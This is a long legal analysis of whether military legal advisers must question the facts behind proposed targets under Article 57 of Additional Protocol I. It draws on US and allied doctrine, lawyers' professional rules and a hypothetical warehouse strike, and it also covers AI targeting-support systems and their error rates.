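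Charles Dunlap, a former deputy head of the Air Force's lawyers who is more sympathetic to the strikes, thinks outsiders cannot yet judge their legality because it is "a very, very fact-dependent question". He also faults the administration for not explaining its reasoning. In September 2026, a federal judge found that the Department of Defense had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes and ordered the government to hand it over for private review (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). By then, the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU. The opinion was still secret on 21 November, when Kalmbacher reported that the ACLU was urging the judge to reject the government's remaining arguments for withholding it (*ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC*, 2026).

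## What does the law of war require to be verified, and by whom?

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before attacking, these people must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. They must also verify that it has no special protection, as a hospital has, and that no other provision of the Protocol prohibits attacking it.

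That list includes questions of both fact and law, and the article makes the same people responsible for both. Armed forces have split the questions between analysts and lawyers, a division the article neither forbids nor provides for.

### The wording of the duty

The phrase "plan or decide" in Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I covers more people than the commander who signs the order, because a staff officer can plan an attack without deciding on it. One speaker at a round table organised by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo tied the duty to people with the authority and practical ability to take precautions (IIHL, 2021). Some states have read the duty more narrowly. Switzerland joined the Protocol on the understanding that Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005.

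Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and states generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, Israel Law Review, 2025) treats a check as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or the chance that the target escapes. Most of the law of war does not let commanders weigh civilian and military interests this way. For example, they may not deliberately bomb a family's house, even if sparing it would put them at a military disadvantage.

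On this reading, a ten-minute call to the analyst is plainly feasible when the warehouse has been on file for weeks, but may not be when a launcher is about to fire. Feasibility also depends on what people know about their own errors. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual lists training, education and red-teaming (having colleagues argue against a conclusion) as ways to reduce the biases that lead staff to misidentify targets, but classes them as precautions the law does not require. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). He argues that if a force knows that a bias causes misidentification and knows how to reduce it, reducing it is part of doing everything feasible. The same reasoning would apply to lawyers' questions if those questions catch errors.

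To verify a target, attackers must establish both that the object they have chosen is a military objective (classification) and that the object in their sights is the one they chose (identification). Wolf imagines a force that gathers careful evidence about a factory and correctly classifies it as military, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only classification, the force could lawfully attack this way, even though its pilots might hit a civilian factory. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake of identification.

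Other parts of Article 57 extend the duty over time. Paragraph 1, the first of the attacker's precautions that Queguiner lists in the International Review of the Red Cross, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Keeping a target database up to date is not an attack, but constant care plausibly includes it. Paragraph 2(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, but does not specify to whom this must become apparent. A lawyer watching a drone's video may be the first to see children at the target. The lawyer usually has no authority to stop the strike, but the person who does is often in the same room.

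Boothby counts 174 states that are parties to the Protocol and owe these duties by treaty. The ICRC finds parallel customary rules on the conduct of hostilities, which apply in civil wars as well as wars between states, and Wolf thinks they probably include the duty to verify. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its manual also requires planners and decision-makers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. The United States thus accepts the duty to verify, but it has been much less comfortable with the rules on what to do when verification leaves the answer unclear.

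### When doubt remains

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". If they doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is in military use, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is not. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces the question to the conference that negotiated the Protocol. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption for persons should last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that someone was about to commit a hostile act, while Australia proposed that it should last until somebody had established the person's status. The delegates accepted neither amendment.

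Hardly anyone thinks that the slightest doubt rules out an attack, since very few attacks would then be lawful. Under the British manual, people get the benefit of the doubt only when it is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under an expert group's manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

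Until the American position changed in July 2023, the Department of Defense's manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Its drafters feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would reward fighters who hide among civilians. Judge advocates learned a version of this position from the Army legal school's deskbook, which, according to Lawfare, stated that the United States did not regard the presumption as legally binding for objects.

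Under the revised text, commanders and other decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the Army's top lawyer, quotes the new wording in the same Lieber Institute series. The wording includes a warning that being a man of military age does not by itself make someone a target. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the law still allows commanders to act quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

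Some critics think the revision goes too far. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out that the Protocol's presumptions apply only when there is doubt, whereas the American presumption seems to require soldiers to start by treating everything around them as civilian. But the new rule is undemanding in one respect, because the information only has to "indicate" a military objective and the manual does not specify how strongly.

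The presumption of civilian status also does little to settle whether a lawyer may accept an analyst's label. If the target folder contained nothing about the warehouse, the lawyer would have to presume it was civilian. But a line reading "assessed rocket store" is itself available information, and it suggests that the warehouse is a military target. The presumption becomes useful only when somebody asks what evidence supports that assessment.

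### Does a legal adviser plan or decide?

Article 57 places the duty to verify on people who plan or decide on attacks. No court seems to have settled whether that includes legal advisers.

One argument against treating lawyers as planners is based on the structure of the Protocol. Article 82 gives lawyers the task of advising commanders, and the drafters could have added a duty to verify targets there if they had wanted one. American judge advocates do not approve targets and cannot veto them. The Sanremo speaker suggested that the duty depends on authority and practical capability, and most advisers have little of either, because they cannot order a drone to take another look. Treating lawyers as planners might also make it easier for a commander to blame them afterwards.

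The argument that the article covers legal advisers rests on what they do. The article applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and planning is a group activity. The senior judge advocate sits on the bodies that consider targets, and an adviser who suggests a smaller bomb or a different hour has changed the plan. In the Baghdad headquarters that Jones describes, the lawyer held one of the red and green paddles. If a red paddle stops a strike, the lawyer is deciding something, even if the job is formally to advise. The American manual applies to people who "plan, authorize, or make other decisions in conducting attacks", which seems wide enough to include that role.

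Whether a military lawyer counts as planning an attack probably depends on the lawyer's function in a particular headquarters. A lawyer who answers a legal question on a written set of facts is hard to describe as a planner, but one who helps choose the weapon and the time, and whose objection would in practice stop the attack, is much closer to being one. Even a lawyer who is clearly not a planner can be responsible for knowingly helping others commit a war crime, so being called an adviser does not protect a lawyer who knows that the stated facts are false.

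Who holds the duty to verify matters less than it might seem, because the commander must do everything feasible to verify the target in any case, and that includes making sensible use of the staff. A lawyer who has read the target folder can ask how old the photograph is with almost no effort.

### Relying on somebody else's assessment

Commanders cannot inspect every target themselves, so the American manual lets decision-makers rely on available information "whether they have personally observed it or obtained it from other persons". Boothby thinks this leaves out a step, because decision-makers must first consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available and only then rely on the parts they find most reliable.

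Suppose a photograph taken yesterday shows that the warehouse is empty, and an analyst could retrieve it in a minute, but nobody has put it in the folder. A commander who reads only the folder has relied on available information without considering all of it. Boothby notes that the manual does not qualify "available" with "reasonably". A lawyer reading the text narrowly could treat the folder as all the evidence.

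Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, on the information available then rather than on what later turned out to be true. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of houses and other property across Finnmark, in northern Norway, while retreating in late 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they did not. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction may well have been unnecessary. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge because, as things appeared at the time, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

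Schmitt and Schauss note that the American manual cites the judgment, known as the Hostage Case, to support its good-faith standard. The case offers limited support, because Rendulic was charged with destroying property without military necessity rather than attacking a misidentified target, and the tribunal was deciding whether he was a criminal. It also applied the law of three decades before Article 57. Boothby makes a similar point about the manual's passage on relying on others, whose footnote draws on material about criminal responsibility. A commander may be innocent of a crime and still have failed to take a legally required precaution.

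Two versions of the warehouse mistake show the difference. In the first, the commander has recent images and reports from two informants who do not know each other, and the analysts have looked for signs of a flour merchant and found none, but the building turns out to hold flour. The mistake is honest and reasonable, and the force has probably complied with Article 57. In the second, the commander has a three-week-old report from one informant, and nobody asks for a drone that is idle nearby. The commander is just as sincere, but the belief is unreasonable because the drone could easily have been used to check the building. A prosecutor who had to prove an intention to attack civilians would fail in both cases, but in the second the force would still have broken the duty to verify.

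A commander can therefore reasonably rely on intelligence only if the system that produces it is sound. In a passage Wolf quotes, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague concluded that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about targets. The commander must also direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets during operations. So a commander who has a sound system may normally trust what it produces unless there are warning signs. A commander or lawyer who knows that the database is years out of date has reason to ask for more information.

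### How certain is certain enough?

The law sets no numerical threshold for reasonable certainty. Scholars have proposed several approaches, and they disagree most about whether attackers may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable.

Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer, borrows from American rules on police searches to propose how much information an attack should require. Corn (2012) explains in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* that American courts require more information the more deeply the police intrude on someone, because mistakes become less tolerable. He would have attackers use a similar scale, without importing the rest of criminal law into war. In Schmitt and Schauss's summary, attacking enemy soldiers or military equipment would require reasonable suspicion, and attacking objects normally in civilian use would require probable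 cause. Attacking civilians who appear to be taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the conclusion is more likely true than not. Attacking unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof.

Corn's scale gives a lawyer a definite question to ask about each target. But somebody has to decide what kind of target it is before choosing the standard, and with a warehouse or a man carrying a rifle, that may be unclear. Probable cause is also a modest test. American courts do not require better-than-even odds, so a building that analysts thought slightly more likely to hold flour than rockets might still pass.

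Schmitt and Schauss propose a framework without fixed tiers, in which an attack is lawful when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the harm from hitting the wrong target, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attackers have identified the target correctly, whether the weapon will destroy it, and whether destroying it will have the wider effect the commander wants.

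The warehouse shows how this works. Let V be the value of destroying the rockets, H the harm of mistakenly destroying a flour store, and p the probability that the building holds rockets. To keep things simple, assume that the bomb will destroy the building either way and that destroying the rockets will have the desired effect. The attack then passes if:

V × p > H × (1 − p), or equivalently p > H ÷ (V + H)

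If the value of destroying the rockets equals the harm from a mistake, the attackers need to be more than 50 per cent sure. If it is worth only a quarter of that harm, they need to be more than 80 per cent sure. If it is worth four times the harm, anything over 20 per cent is enough, although up to four out of five such attacks would then hit the wrong target. That result is difficult to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. Schmitt and Schauss would answer that the formula is an aid to thinking, not something to apply mechanically, and that the law separately rules out attacks based on speculation. But a 20 per cent chance based on good intelligence is not speculation, and the formula does not exclude it.

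According to Schmitt and Schauss, the legal philosopher Adil Haque would require attackers to be reasonably convinced that a person is a lawful target, however valuable the target may be. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the military value of the suspected target falls. A reasonable belief might justify attacking a suspected insurgent leader when there is no chance to learn more, while attacking somebody who seems to do minor paperwork for the group might require near-certainty. Haque reasons that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous one.

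Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law, and argue that their own balancing is closer to what states say and do. They have a point about state practice, which consistently makes the required certainty depend on circumstances. But Haque's minimum gives the presumption practical effect and avoids the 20 per cent result. It covers only persons, so it does not settle the warehouse case.

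All three proposals make it hard for a lawyer to give advice knowing only how a target has been labelled. The lawyer cannot tell whether the evidence meets Corn's standard, exceeds Haque's minimum or satisfies the formula without knowing how likely the identification is to be correct and what supports it. Lawyers who do not estimate that likelihood themselves must get the estimate from someone else.

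### When software proposes the target

AI decision-support systems raise the same questions for many targets at once. Wolf examines these questions through a 2024 report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to rate Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration.

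With such a system, mistakes can begin long before anyone sees a name. Someone decides that members of a group are lawful targets as a class, and someone chooses software to help find them and selects the features it will look for. The software then classifies people, an operator confirms or rejects each result, and the force has to locate the person, which means identifying them again. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify applies at every stage, since an error at any of them can kill a civilian.

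The features are usually proxies, signs that tend to go with membership of the group. Those reported for Lavender included changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Neither makes anyone a lawful target. A uniform is also a proxy, but normally a far more reliable one. Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure how often the people the system flags are civilians. If the error rate is extremely high and operators do not correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids outright.

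The error rate also determines which further checks are feasible. Suppose a better set of features would halve the errors but delay the system's use. If 20% of the people flagged are civilians, the improvement would remove 100 civilians from a list of 1,000. If 1% are civilians, it would remove five. The law might require the delay only for the less accurate system, but nobody can tell which kind of system they have without measuring its error rate.

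Setting the threshold involves a similar choice. In Wolf's example, people who match every feature are 99 per cent likely to be members of the group, but half of the members do not match every feature. Lowering the threshold finds more members but also flags more civilians. Whoever sets the threshold applies a standard of certainty to thousands of people, and ought to be able to defend it as a commander would defend the standard used for a single person.

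An operator can then catch some of the remaining errors by asking whether the result looks right or by checking information the software has not used. The reported check on Lavender's results was whether the person was male. This check removes women flagged by mistake, but it doesn't identify civilian men flagged by mistake.

A lawyer's involvement may end early. Forces sometimes declare all active members of a group lawful targets, after which soldiers may attack anyone they positively identify as a member. The legal advice about the group can be correct even if many people are wrongly identified as members. Boothby, discussing automated defences against very fast weapons, suggests provisionally that the duty of good faith extends to the people who procure, test, install and monitor such systems. If that is also true of systems that propose targets, it would be useful for a legal adviser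 to ask for the system's error rate before it proposes anyone.

### What the Protocol leaves to each state

The attacking side as a whole owes the duty to verify. If an analyst knows that the newest image is a year old and the commander does not, the commander's trust in the target folder is not enough to show that the force did everything feasible. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, so the state cannot excuse a failure to check by showing that each officer trusted the one before. Somebody has to know where the information came from, how old it is and what else might explain it, and the commander has to hear about any serious weakness.

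The Protocol does not require the person who verifies a target to be a lawyer. A state could comply even if its legal advisers never questioned a fact, as long as other people checked the facts properly. It could also order its advisers to return any target folder that does not give the date of the latest image. For most advisers, then, any firm duty to challenge the facts must come from their own military's orders or their profession's rules.

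## When do doctrine and professional rules tell advisers to challenge the facts?

Military doctrine mostly tells legal advisers to apply the law to a proposed target, and seldom to check whether the description of the target is true. The clearest exception is a passage on dynamic targets in US Air Force doctrine. The legal profession's own rules go further and call for lawyers to look into the facts of a matter as well as the law.

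Doctrine is a force's published guidance on how to do its work, and forces differ in how binding they make it. American commanders must follow the joint targeting manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14—Targeting* describes doctrine as proven guidance that "does not have legal standing", unlike the formal instructions that contain policy. An adviser who doesn't ask a question that doctrine recommends has not necessarily broken a rule, but an investigator may later ask why.

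### American targeting and legal doctrine

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 manual, the staff judge advocate, the senior lawyer in a headquarters, "reviews target selection and force assignment for legal compliance". The manual does not list confirming what the target is among that lawyer's duties. The commander is ultimately responsible for validating targets but can delegate the task to the targeting board. Under the manual, a fully developed target should still have enough intelligence behind it to meet legal as well as operational requirements, so a lawyer could reasonably ask whether a target's folder meets that standard.

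The manual's legal appendix sets out the duty to cancel or suspend attacks. There, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that "target intelligence may be found to be faulty", but they do not specify who should look for faults.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, finds a stronger rule in the same appendix, citing one paragraph as requiring targeting staff to use current data. In the 2018 edition, that paragraph explains the phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time" from the definition of a military objective. Its example is a school, shop or museum that becomes a military objective when enemy troops move in and may stop being one when they leave. A lawyer can infer that an old report may not be enough, but the paragraph does not tell anyone to check dates. *When Intelligence Fails* also says operational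 lawyers share responsibility for verification, whereas the 2018 appendix asks planners to ensure that forces attack military objectives and not civilian objects.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a separate, more detailed instruction on developing targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that the 230-page instruction warns in bold type that a failure of "due diligence" can have serious strategic consequences. That warning is about target development, which is mainly the work of planners and analysts.

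The U.S. Army's *Legal Support to Operations* (2023) comes closest to limiting the lawyer's task to applying the law. It describes legal support to targeting in large-scale combat as "mainly the application of" the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and several other sets of rules.

But the Army also expects its lawyers to deal with assumptions. It defines a planning assumption as something the staff treat as true, without positive proof, because they cannot plan without it. A legal assumption is a supposition that a legal restriction does or does not apply, and lawyers must resolve the underlying ambiguity through research, analysis and consultation with lawyers at higher headquarters. This requirement was probably meant for unclear law, but whether a restriction applies can also depend on the facts. The ban on attacking civilian objects may or may not protect the warehouse,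 depending on what is inside, so a lawyer who advises that the ban does not apply is assuming that the warehouse contains rockets.

Montgomery, in *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, describes the job in similar terms. Montgomery was the legal member of the group at US European Command that reviewed all fixed targets during the 1999 Kosovo campaign, and writes that legal advisers help ensure that a decision to attack rests on "known facts or reasonable assumptions" and speak up when an assumption goes beyond what a reasonable person would accept. Montgomery adds that assumptions usually come to light only after someone has sifted through the facts. A lawyer who reads only the conclusion will therefore miss most of them.

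The Army gives some protection to lawyers who raise such points. A brigade's senior lawyer advises the commander directly on the law, and nobody in the Department of Defense may interfere with that advice or with the lawyer's access to the commander. But the brigade's executive officer may supervise the same lawyer's general planning work. A doubt may therefore be better protected when the lawyer phrases it as legal advice ("this evidence doesn't give you reasonable certainty") than when it sounds like one staff officer's opinion of another's work ("I don't think that's a rocket store").

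The most direct instruction to look at the facts is in the U.S. Air Force's *Legal Support* (2020). According to its chapter *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center*, a judge advocate advising on a dynamic target considers what affects positive identification, including "the sufficiency and accuracy of target data". A lawyer can hardly consider whether data are accurate without asking about them, so this involves more than applying the law to a target as others have described it. The chapter does not require the lawyer to confirm the identification.

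For planned targets, the same chapter has lawyers review targets, tactics and weapons for compliance with the law, but it doesn't mention the accuracy of the data. The U.S. Air Force thus asks lawyers to pay most attention to the facts about dynamic targets, when they have the least time and must give critical advice "immediately". It may have assumed that analysts would already have settled the facts about planned targets. The Air Force evidently thinks its lawyers can weigh factual evidence, because when someone reports a possible violation of the law of war after a strike, judge advocates and paralegals review all the available information to help the commander decide whether the report is credible.

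Other American texts offer more general support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 1-04* covers how legal support is organised from the Joint Staff down to a task force, though by 2023 the Army was referring its lawyers to JP 3-84 as the joint baseline. The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) is a "how to" guide to help judge advocates recognise and resolve problems in the field. It is not official policy and does not claim to give "the school solution", so a lawyer can cite it to a reluctant commander only as good practice, not as an order.

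### The 2023 instruction on civilian harm

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) is an instruction, which carries more weight than a handbook. It took effect on 21 December 2023 and assigns responsibilities across the department for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It followed a 2022 action plan that treated confirmation bias, or favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, as a cause of misidentified targets. The plan also provided for civilian harm specialists on commanders' staffs, which would give a lawyer with doubts a colleague to support them.

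The instruction still seems to be formally in force, since the Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum of 9 June, lists it as a reference. The programme itself has fared much worse. Soon after becoming Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In May 2026, an evaluation of the 2022 plan's implementation by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). A Lawfare article also accuses the Trump administration of failing to implement the 2023 instruction.

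By August 2026, Defense One was reporting that a backlash over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration. Until then, a lawyer can cite the instruction but may find few staff assigned to carry it out.

### Allied doctrine

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 doctrine publication, lawyers take part in planning from the early stage of "joint intelligence preparation of the battlespace", when staff build up their picture of the enemy and the surroundings. An adviser who is there may learn how analysts classified a building, which is harder to discover from a finished target folder. The Ministry also lists the legal adviser among the commander's principal staff officers. Both arrangements make it easier for advisers to ask about the analysts' work, but neither is an instruction to test it.

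In a coalition, lawyers may have to work with more than one set of rules. American commanders in a multinational force should follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. NATO's AJP-3.9, like the American manual, leaves the decision to attack with the commander and gives the lawyer an advisory role. The U.S. Army warns its lawyers that partners' treaty obligations, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, can complicate targeting.

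Allies may also need different facts about the same target. A lawyer from a state that rejects the American category of "war-sustaining" objects would have to ask whether a warehouse storing an armed group's trade goods also holds anything that contributes to the fighting itself.

### What professional rules add

Judge advocates must also follow professional conduct rules. The Army's rules are in Army Regulation 27-26, and the civilian bodies that license Army lawyers can discipline them too. The Army based its rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), so the central duties are much the same.

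The duty of competence bears most directly on the facts. According to the ABA's commentary, competent work includes "inquiry into and analysis of the factual and legal elements of the problem". How much preparation a lawyer needs depends partly on what is at stake, which in a strike is people's lives. A lawyer who calls a warehouse a military objective without knowing the age of the evidence has addressed only the legal elements.

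Lawyers must also exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. For a military adviser, candour plausibly includes telling the commander that a legal conclusion depends on a single three-week-old report, even when the report's author is present.

Under these duties, lawyers may ordinarily rely on the facts that a client gives them. An Army lawyer's client is usually the Army, not the individual commander, and the analysts work for the Army too. The analysts are like a company's engineers, whose measurements the company's lawyer would not normally redo. But if the engineers report that a bridge is sound and a photograph in the same file shows a crack, the lawyer has to ask about the crack.

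The ABA's Formal Opinion 491 (April 2020) deals with lawyers who have reason to suspect a client. The ABA wrote it for civilian practice outside the courtroom, where a client might want help with a transaction that launders money. Lawyers may not assist conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent. Under the opinion, a lawyer aware of facts that make such conduct highly probable must inquire further, and a lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out is treated as knowing. The ABA adds that competence and other duties can require questions even when the suspicion is weaker.

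Opinion 491 fits targeting decisions badly. Suppose the analysts think it 70 per cent likely that the warehouse stores rockets. The remaining 30 per cent is a serious risk of a mistake, but not a high probability of a crime, because a commander who honestly mistakes flour for rockets does not intend to attack a civilian object. The opinion's main rule would cover a lawyer who had strong grounds to think that a commander was inventing evidence, which must be much rarer than honest error. For honest error, the ordinary duties of competence and candour matter more. The opinion's principle that a lawyer cannot use deliberate ignorance as an excuse still applies.

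### Signs that call for a question

Lawyers have to piece together a list of warning signs from these texts and the law itself. The most useful ones are below, applied to the warehouse.

| Sign | Why it matters | What the adviser could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Old information | A building's status depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack | When did anyone last see rockets there? |
| A single source | The data may be accurate but insufficient | What points to rockets apart from the informant? |
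| A contradiction | Competent advice has to account for facts that do not fit | Why does a rocket store have customers coming in all day? |
| A normally civilian object | In case of doubt, the law presumes civilian use | Has anyone looked for signs of an ordinary business? |
| An unexplained conclusion | Nobody can judge an assumption without knowing what it is | What makes the analysts think this is a rocket store? |

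The texts support some of these signs better than others. The joint manual's example of troops leaving a school is a good reason to ask how old the intelligence is, and the Air Force's word "sufficiency" plainly covers reliance on one source. The case for pursuing contradictions comes mostly from the professional rules.

None of these signs is enough by itself to rule out a strike. A single informant may have first-hand knowledge, for example from carrying the rockets into the building, and a good answer to the adviser's question may quickly resolve the doubt.

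A duty that depends on warning signs can also fail because paperwork can remove them, as it removed "probably" in the warehouse example. The lawyer may then have nothing to react to except the missing explanation. The Air Force's instruction on dynamic targets avoids this problem by having the lawyer consider the data whether or not anything looks suspicious. Extending it to planned targets would be a small change to the text, and lawyers would usually have more time to comply.

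### If the answer is not good enough

Suppose the adviser asks about the warehouse and learns that the only evidence of rockets is one informant's three-week-old report. The analyst is still confident. The adviser has several options and need not use them in a strict order.

The adviser can ask the staff to find missing information about a target. Under the joint manual, analysts who lack information request it and ask for new collection, such as a drone flight, unless the target is time-sensitive. A lawyer's doubt can lead analysts to make such a request.

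The adviser can also record the assumption behind the advice. Army legal offices keep a "legal running estimate", a continuously updated record that may include assumptions, pending requests for information and the status of places on the no-strike list. A useful entry for the warehouse would state that the advice depends on rockets still being there, and that the last report of them is three weeks old. The commander should see the same wording, because a note that stays in the legal office does nothing to protect the family next door, even if it may protect the lawyer later.

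If the gap is serious, the adviser can recommend waiting, which gives the commander an option besides accepting or rejecting the target. Army lawyers must assess legal risks and ways to reduce them for commanders, and the Army's examples of legal risk include "choosing expediency over fair application of the principles of proportionality and distinction". The adviser might say that the evidence does not yet support reasonable certainty and that a drone could be overhead by evening.

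An adviser who still disagrees with the commander can go to a more senior lawyer. A statute allows a command's staff judge advocate to communicate directly with counterparts at higher and lower commands, or with the Judge Advocate General, the Army's top lawyer. The U.S. Army lists situations in which a brigade lawyer may need guidance from above, such as unclear rules of engagement or a plan to contradict a higher office's legal opinion. The list, which is not meant to be complete, does not include disputes over what a building contains. The Army's conduct rules also provide for referral to higher legal authority when a lawyer knows that an official intends to break the law, but doubt about a building's contents would rarely amount to such knowledge.

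In Britain, the legal chain runs alongside the operational one, from lawyers in the deployed headquarters through the permanent joint headquarters to the Ministry of Defence's legal advisers. The Attorney General can also advise on legal issues in operations already under way. The U.S. Navy JAG Corps' *National Security Law* describes a central Navy division that advises on targeting.

A senior lawyer can speak to a more senior commander and may have access to intelligence that a junior lawyer does not, though seniority gives no better view of the target itself. Access to intelligence is a practical problem at every level, and the Army tells legal offices to arrange the necessary clearances early. An adviser who is not allowed to see the basis for an identification can at least tell the commander that they have not seen it.

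Asking superiors for help also takes time and a working connection. A brigade combat team has three judge advocates, who handle discipline, contracts and investigations as well as targeting. In a large war, the U.S. Army expects junior lawyers to work far from their seniors while the enemy disrupts their networks, and it wants legal offices to have backup means of communication and reference material they can use offline. A lawyer in that position may have to settle for asking one question and stating plainly what is unknown.

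### When the assessment comes from software

These texts contain much less guidance for a lawyer who doubts a machine's assessment. In the 2018 joint manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage commanders to automate targeting steps where possible, provided that staff keep exercising due diligence. They also want experts consulted on whether automated data are suitable. That advice, like their warning against relying on automation, is for targeting staff, and the manual's list of the lawyer's duties does not mention automation. The short "Automation" passage in the Army's 2023 legal manual is about lawyers' own access to online platforms and legal networks.

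A lawyer with doubts about software can seek advice. The U.S. Navy JAG Corps' national security law division advises on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, among other subjects. The Air Force's phrase "target data" is also broad enough to cover a score or label that software produced, which would give a lawyer grounds to ask for the system's error rate.

The warning signs still apply, but they are harder to recognise. Software may produce a label this morning from a ten-year-old record, so the lawyer has to ask how old the underlying information is, not just when the label was produced. Two systems that agree may have drawn on the same database, which makes them closer to one source than two. An unexplained conclusion is the most awkward sign to deal with. If a lawyer asks why the warehouse looks like a rocket store and the analyst answers that the system ranked it highly, the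 lawyer knows where the label came from but still doesn't know what evidence supports it.

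## What do advisers ask in practice, and what discourages them?

Doctrine leaves most questions about the facts to the adviser's own judgment, so what advisers ask depends a good deal on habit. Two American lawyers have described their habits in some detail.

Huntley worked in a strike cell, where most targets appeared at short notice. To help establish positive identification, Huntley looked at how reliable the source was and what the analyst's conclusion rested on. This often "involved nothing more than asking questions", such as how recently the material was collected and what connected the person or building to the enemy. Huntley also had analysts explain why they thought a target was lawful, and asked them for "specific and articulable facts".

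That phrase comes from American law on police stops, which requires an officer to point to such facts, not just a hunch. The standard is low enough that an analyst could meet it with fairly weak evidence. But once the analyst has named the evidence, other people can judge whether it amounts to reasonable certainty. Huntley found that the answers either confirmed the analysis or exposed a gap.

A former officer who had deployed with a classified special operations unit told The New York Times that the unit interpreted the rules on self-defence so broadly that in some cases it could attack a car driving miles from friendly forces. Huntley, who uses such a car as an example, would have wanted more evidence before anyone fired, such as an intercepted conversation suggesting that the people inside were on their way to an attack, or intelligence that the car had just left a known bomb factory or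 been carrying fighters to and from the front line. Such evidence would be unlikely to exist for an ordinary car.

The officer and Huntley may have served in units with different habits. The Times also accused some strike-cell personnel of deliberately misdescribing strikes as self-defence because such strikes face fewer restrictions. If they did, a lawyer who asked good questions would have received false answers.

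Montgomery, at US European Command, had much longer to ask questions. Montgomery attended one of the first meetings of the Kosovo planning group in July 1998, months before the bombing began, while the staff were developing and revising sets of targets. The assumptions to look for concerned the weather, the weapon's effectiveness, whether people would be present and how the strike would affect the enemy. The last matters legally because the claim of military advantage depends on it. Montgomery thought that forces had become much better at hitting targets than at knowing which ones to hit to achieve a given result.

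Montgomery expects commanders to make reasonable efforts to uncover the facts, but "clairvoyance is not a requirement". A legal adviser, like anyone else involved, may offer an opinion on any aspect of an operation. Huntley's rule against overriding the expert is stricter, but the two views are compatible if the commander hears the lawyer's opinion alongside the analyst's.

Both lawyers describe their own good practice, and an adviser who accepted whatever the analysts wrote would have less reason to publish an account of it. Jones's interviews come closer to showing advisers accepting assessments without question, since approvals by coloured paddle in Baghdad sometimes left no time to talk to the analyst.

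### Five questions about the warehouse

Suppose a commander plans to strike a warehouse tomorrow night. The target folder describes it as an "assessed rocket store", and the analyst puts the likelihood of that at 70 per cent. The adviser has twenty minutes with the analyst.

The adviser first asks what anyone saw or heard. The analyst answers that lorries came on six nights and that an informant watched men carry in long crates. So nobody has seen a rocket, and the label is an inference from the crates. If the analyst could say only that the place "fits the pattern", the adviser would know there were no specific facts to discuss.

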